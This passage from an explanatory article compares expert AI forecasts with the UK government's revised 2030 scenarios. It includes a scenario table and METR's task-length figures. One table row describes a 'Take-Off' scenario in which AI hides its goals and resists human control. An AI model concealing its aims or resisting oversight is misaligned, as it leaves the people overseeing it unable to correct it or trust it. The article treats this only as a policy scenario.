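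These misses are a reason to put less weight on the 2050 forecast, but they all concern tests with clear answers. The panel may have underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics and coding and still be right about how long it will take to outperform lawyers, managers and therapists at nearly everything they do. The panel's forecasts have moved only a little towards the companies'. On a ten-point scale of a technology's importance, where 8 is comparable to electricity, experts who answered in both 2025 and 2026 raised their average forecast for AI in 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06.

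### How Britain revised its scenarios for 2030

In June 2026 the Government Office for Science replaced the five scenarios it had first written in 2023, saying that AI had become much more capable, investment and use had grown quickly, and geopolitics had changed. ChatGPT had gone from about 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to about 800 million in late 2025, Chinese companies led in open models, and the United States had moved from prioritising safety to prioritising growth.

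| 2026 scenario | Closest scenario from 2023 | AI by 2030 | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI disappoints | Better than people at a minority of mental tasks | Companies find new uses for AI even when progress slows |
| Open Frontier | AI "Wild West" | Better than people at a minority of mental tasks | Now represents a slowdown; more attention to the benefits of open models |
| Augmented Growth | None; replaces "Unpredictable advanced AI" | As good as most people at most mental tasks | Adds a future with an economic boom and fairly safe systems |
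| Transformation Economy | AI disrupts the workforce | As good as most people at most mental tasks | Far more businesses use AI |
| Take-Off | Advanced AI on a knife edge | Better than experts at virtually all mental tasks | AI hides its goals and resists human control |

The revision brought official thinking much closer to the companies' forecasts. In 2023 only the "knife edge" scenario resembled them. Now AI at least matches most people at most mental tasks in three of the five scenarios, and officials describe two of those three as a continuation of current trends. Even in the slowest scenarios, AI writes nearly all code. AI can do more in Open Frontier than in its predecessor, but officials gave it the lowest capability score, 1 out of 5 compared with 3 for the predecessor, because advances in the technology had shifted the scale.

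Officials still did not adopt any company's timeline. They again gave no probabilities, and even in the Take-Off scenario AI does not surpass experts until 2029, at least a year after Amodei's window ends. They also repeated their 2023 advice not to concentrate on AGI. But their warnings had become stronger. In 2023 they could not rule out an existential threat, and in 2026 they wrote that AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms" unless governments intervened.

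Shane Legg, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and several university economists and computer scientists were among the outside experts who advised on or reviewed the new scenarios. Legg had done the same for the government's work in 2023. Officials also had public evidence that did not exist in 2023. They cite METR's finding that the length of software tasks a model could complete with a 50% success rate grew from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a doubling roughly every three months. Elsewhere the same document gives a doubling time of seven months, which would have raised 4 minutes to only about 40 minutes over that period.

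The two slow scenarios already look doubtful. In both, AI in 2030 still struggles to produce new insights. Officials list mathematics only in the faster scenarios as a field where AI far outperforms experts. The autumn's proofs appeared within months of the scenarios' publication. The slow scenarios no longer describe mathematics, though AI could still stall in other fields.

At least one ministry had stopped treating slow progress as a serious possibility before the proofs appeared. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios for its own planning, it assumed AI would be highly capable and used only the three with faster progress. This saves effort if the companies are right, but if they are wrong, the department will not have tested its plans for hospitals and care homes against AI that falls short of the forecasts.
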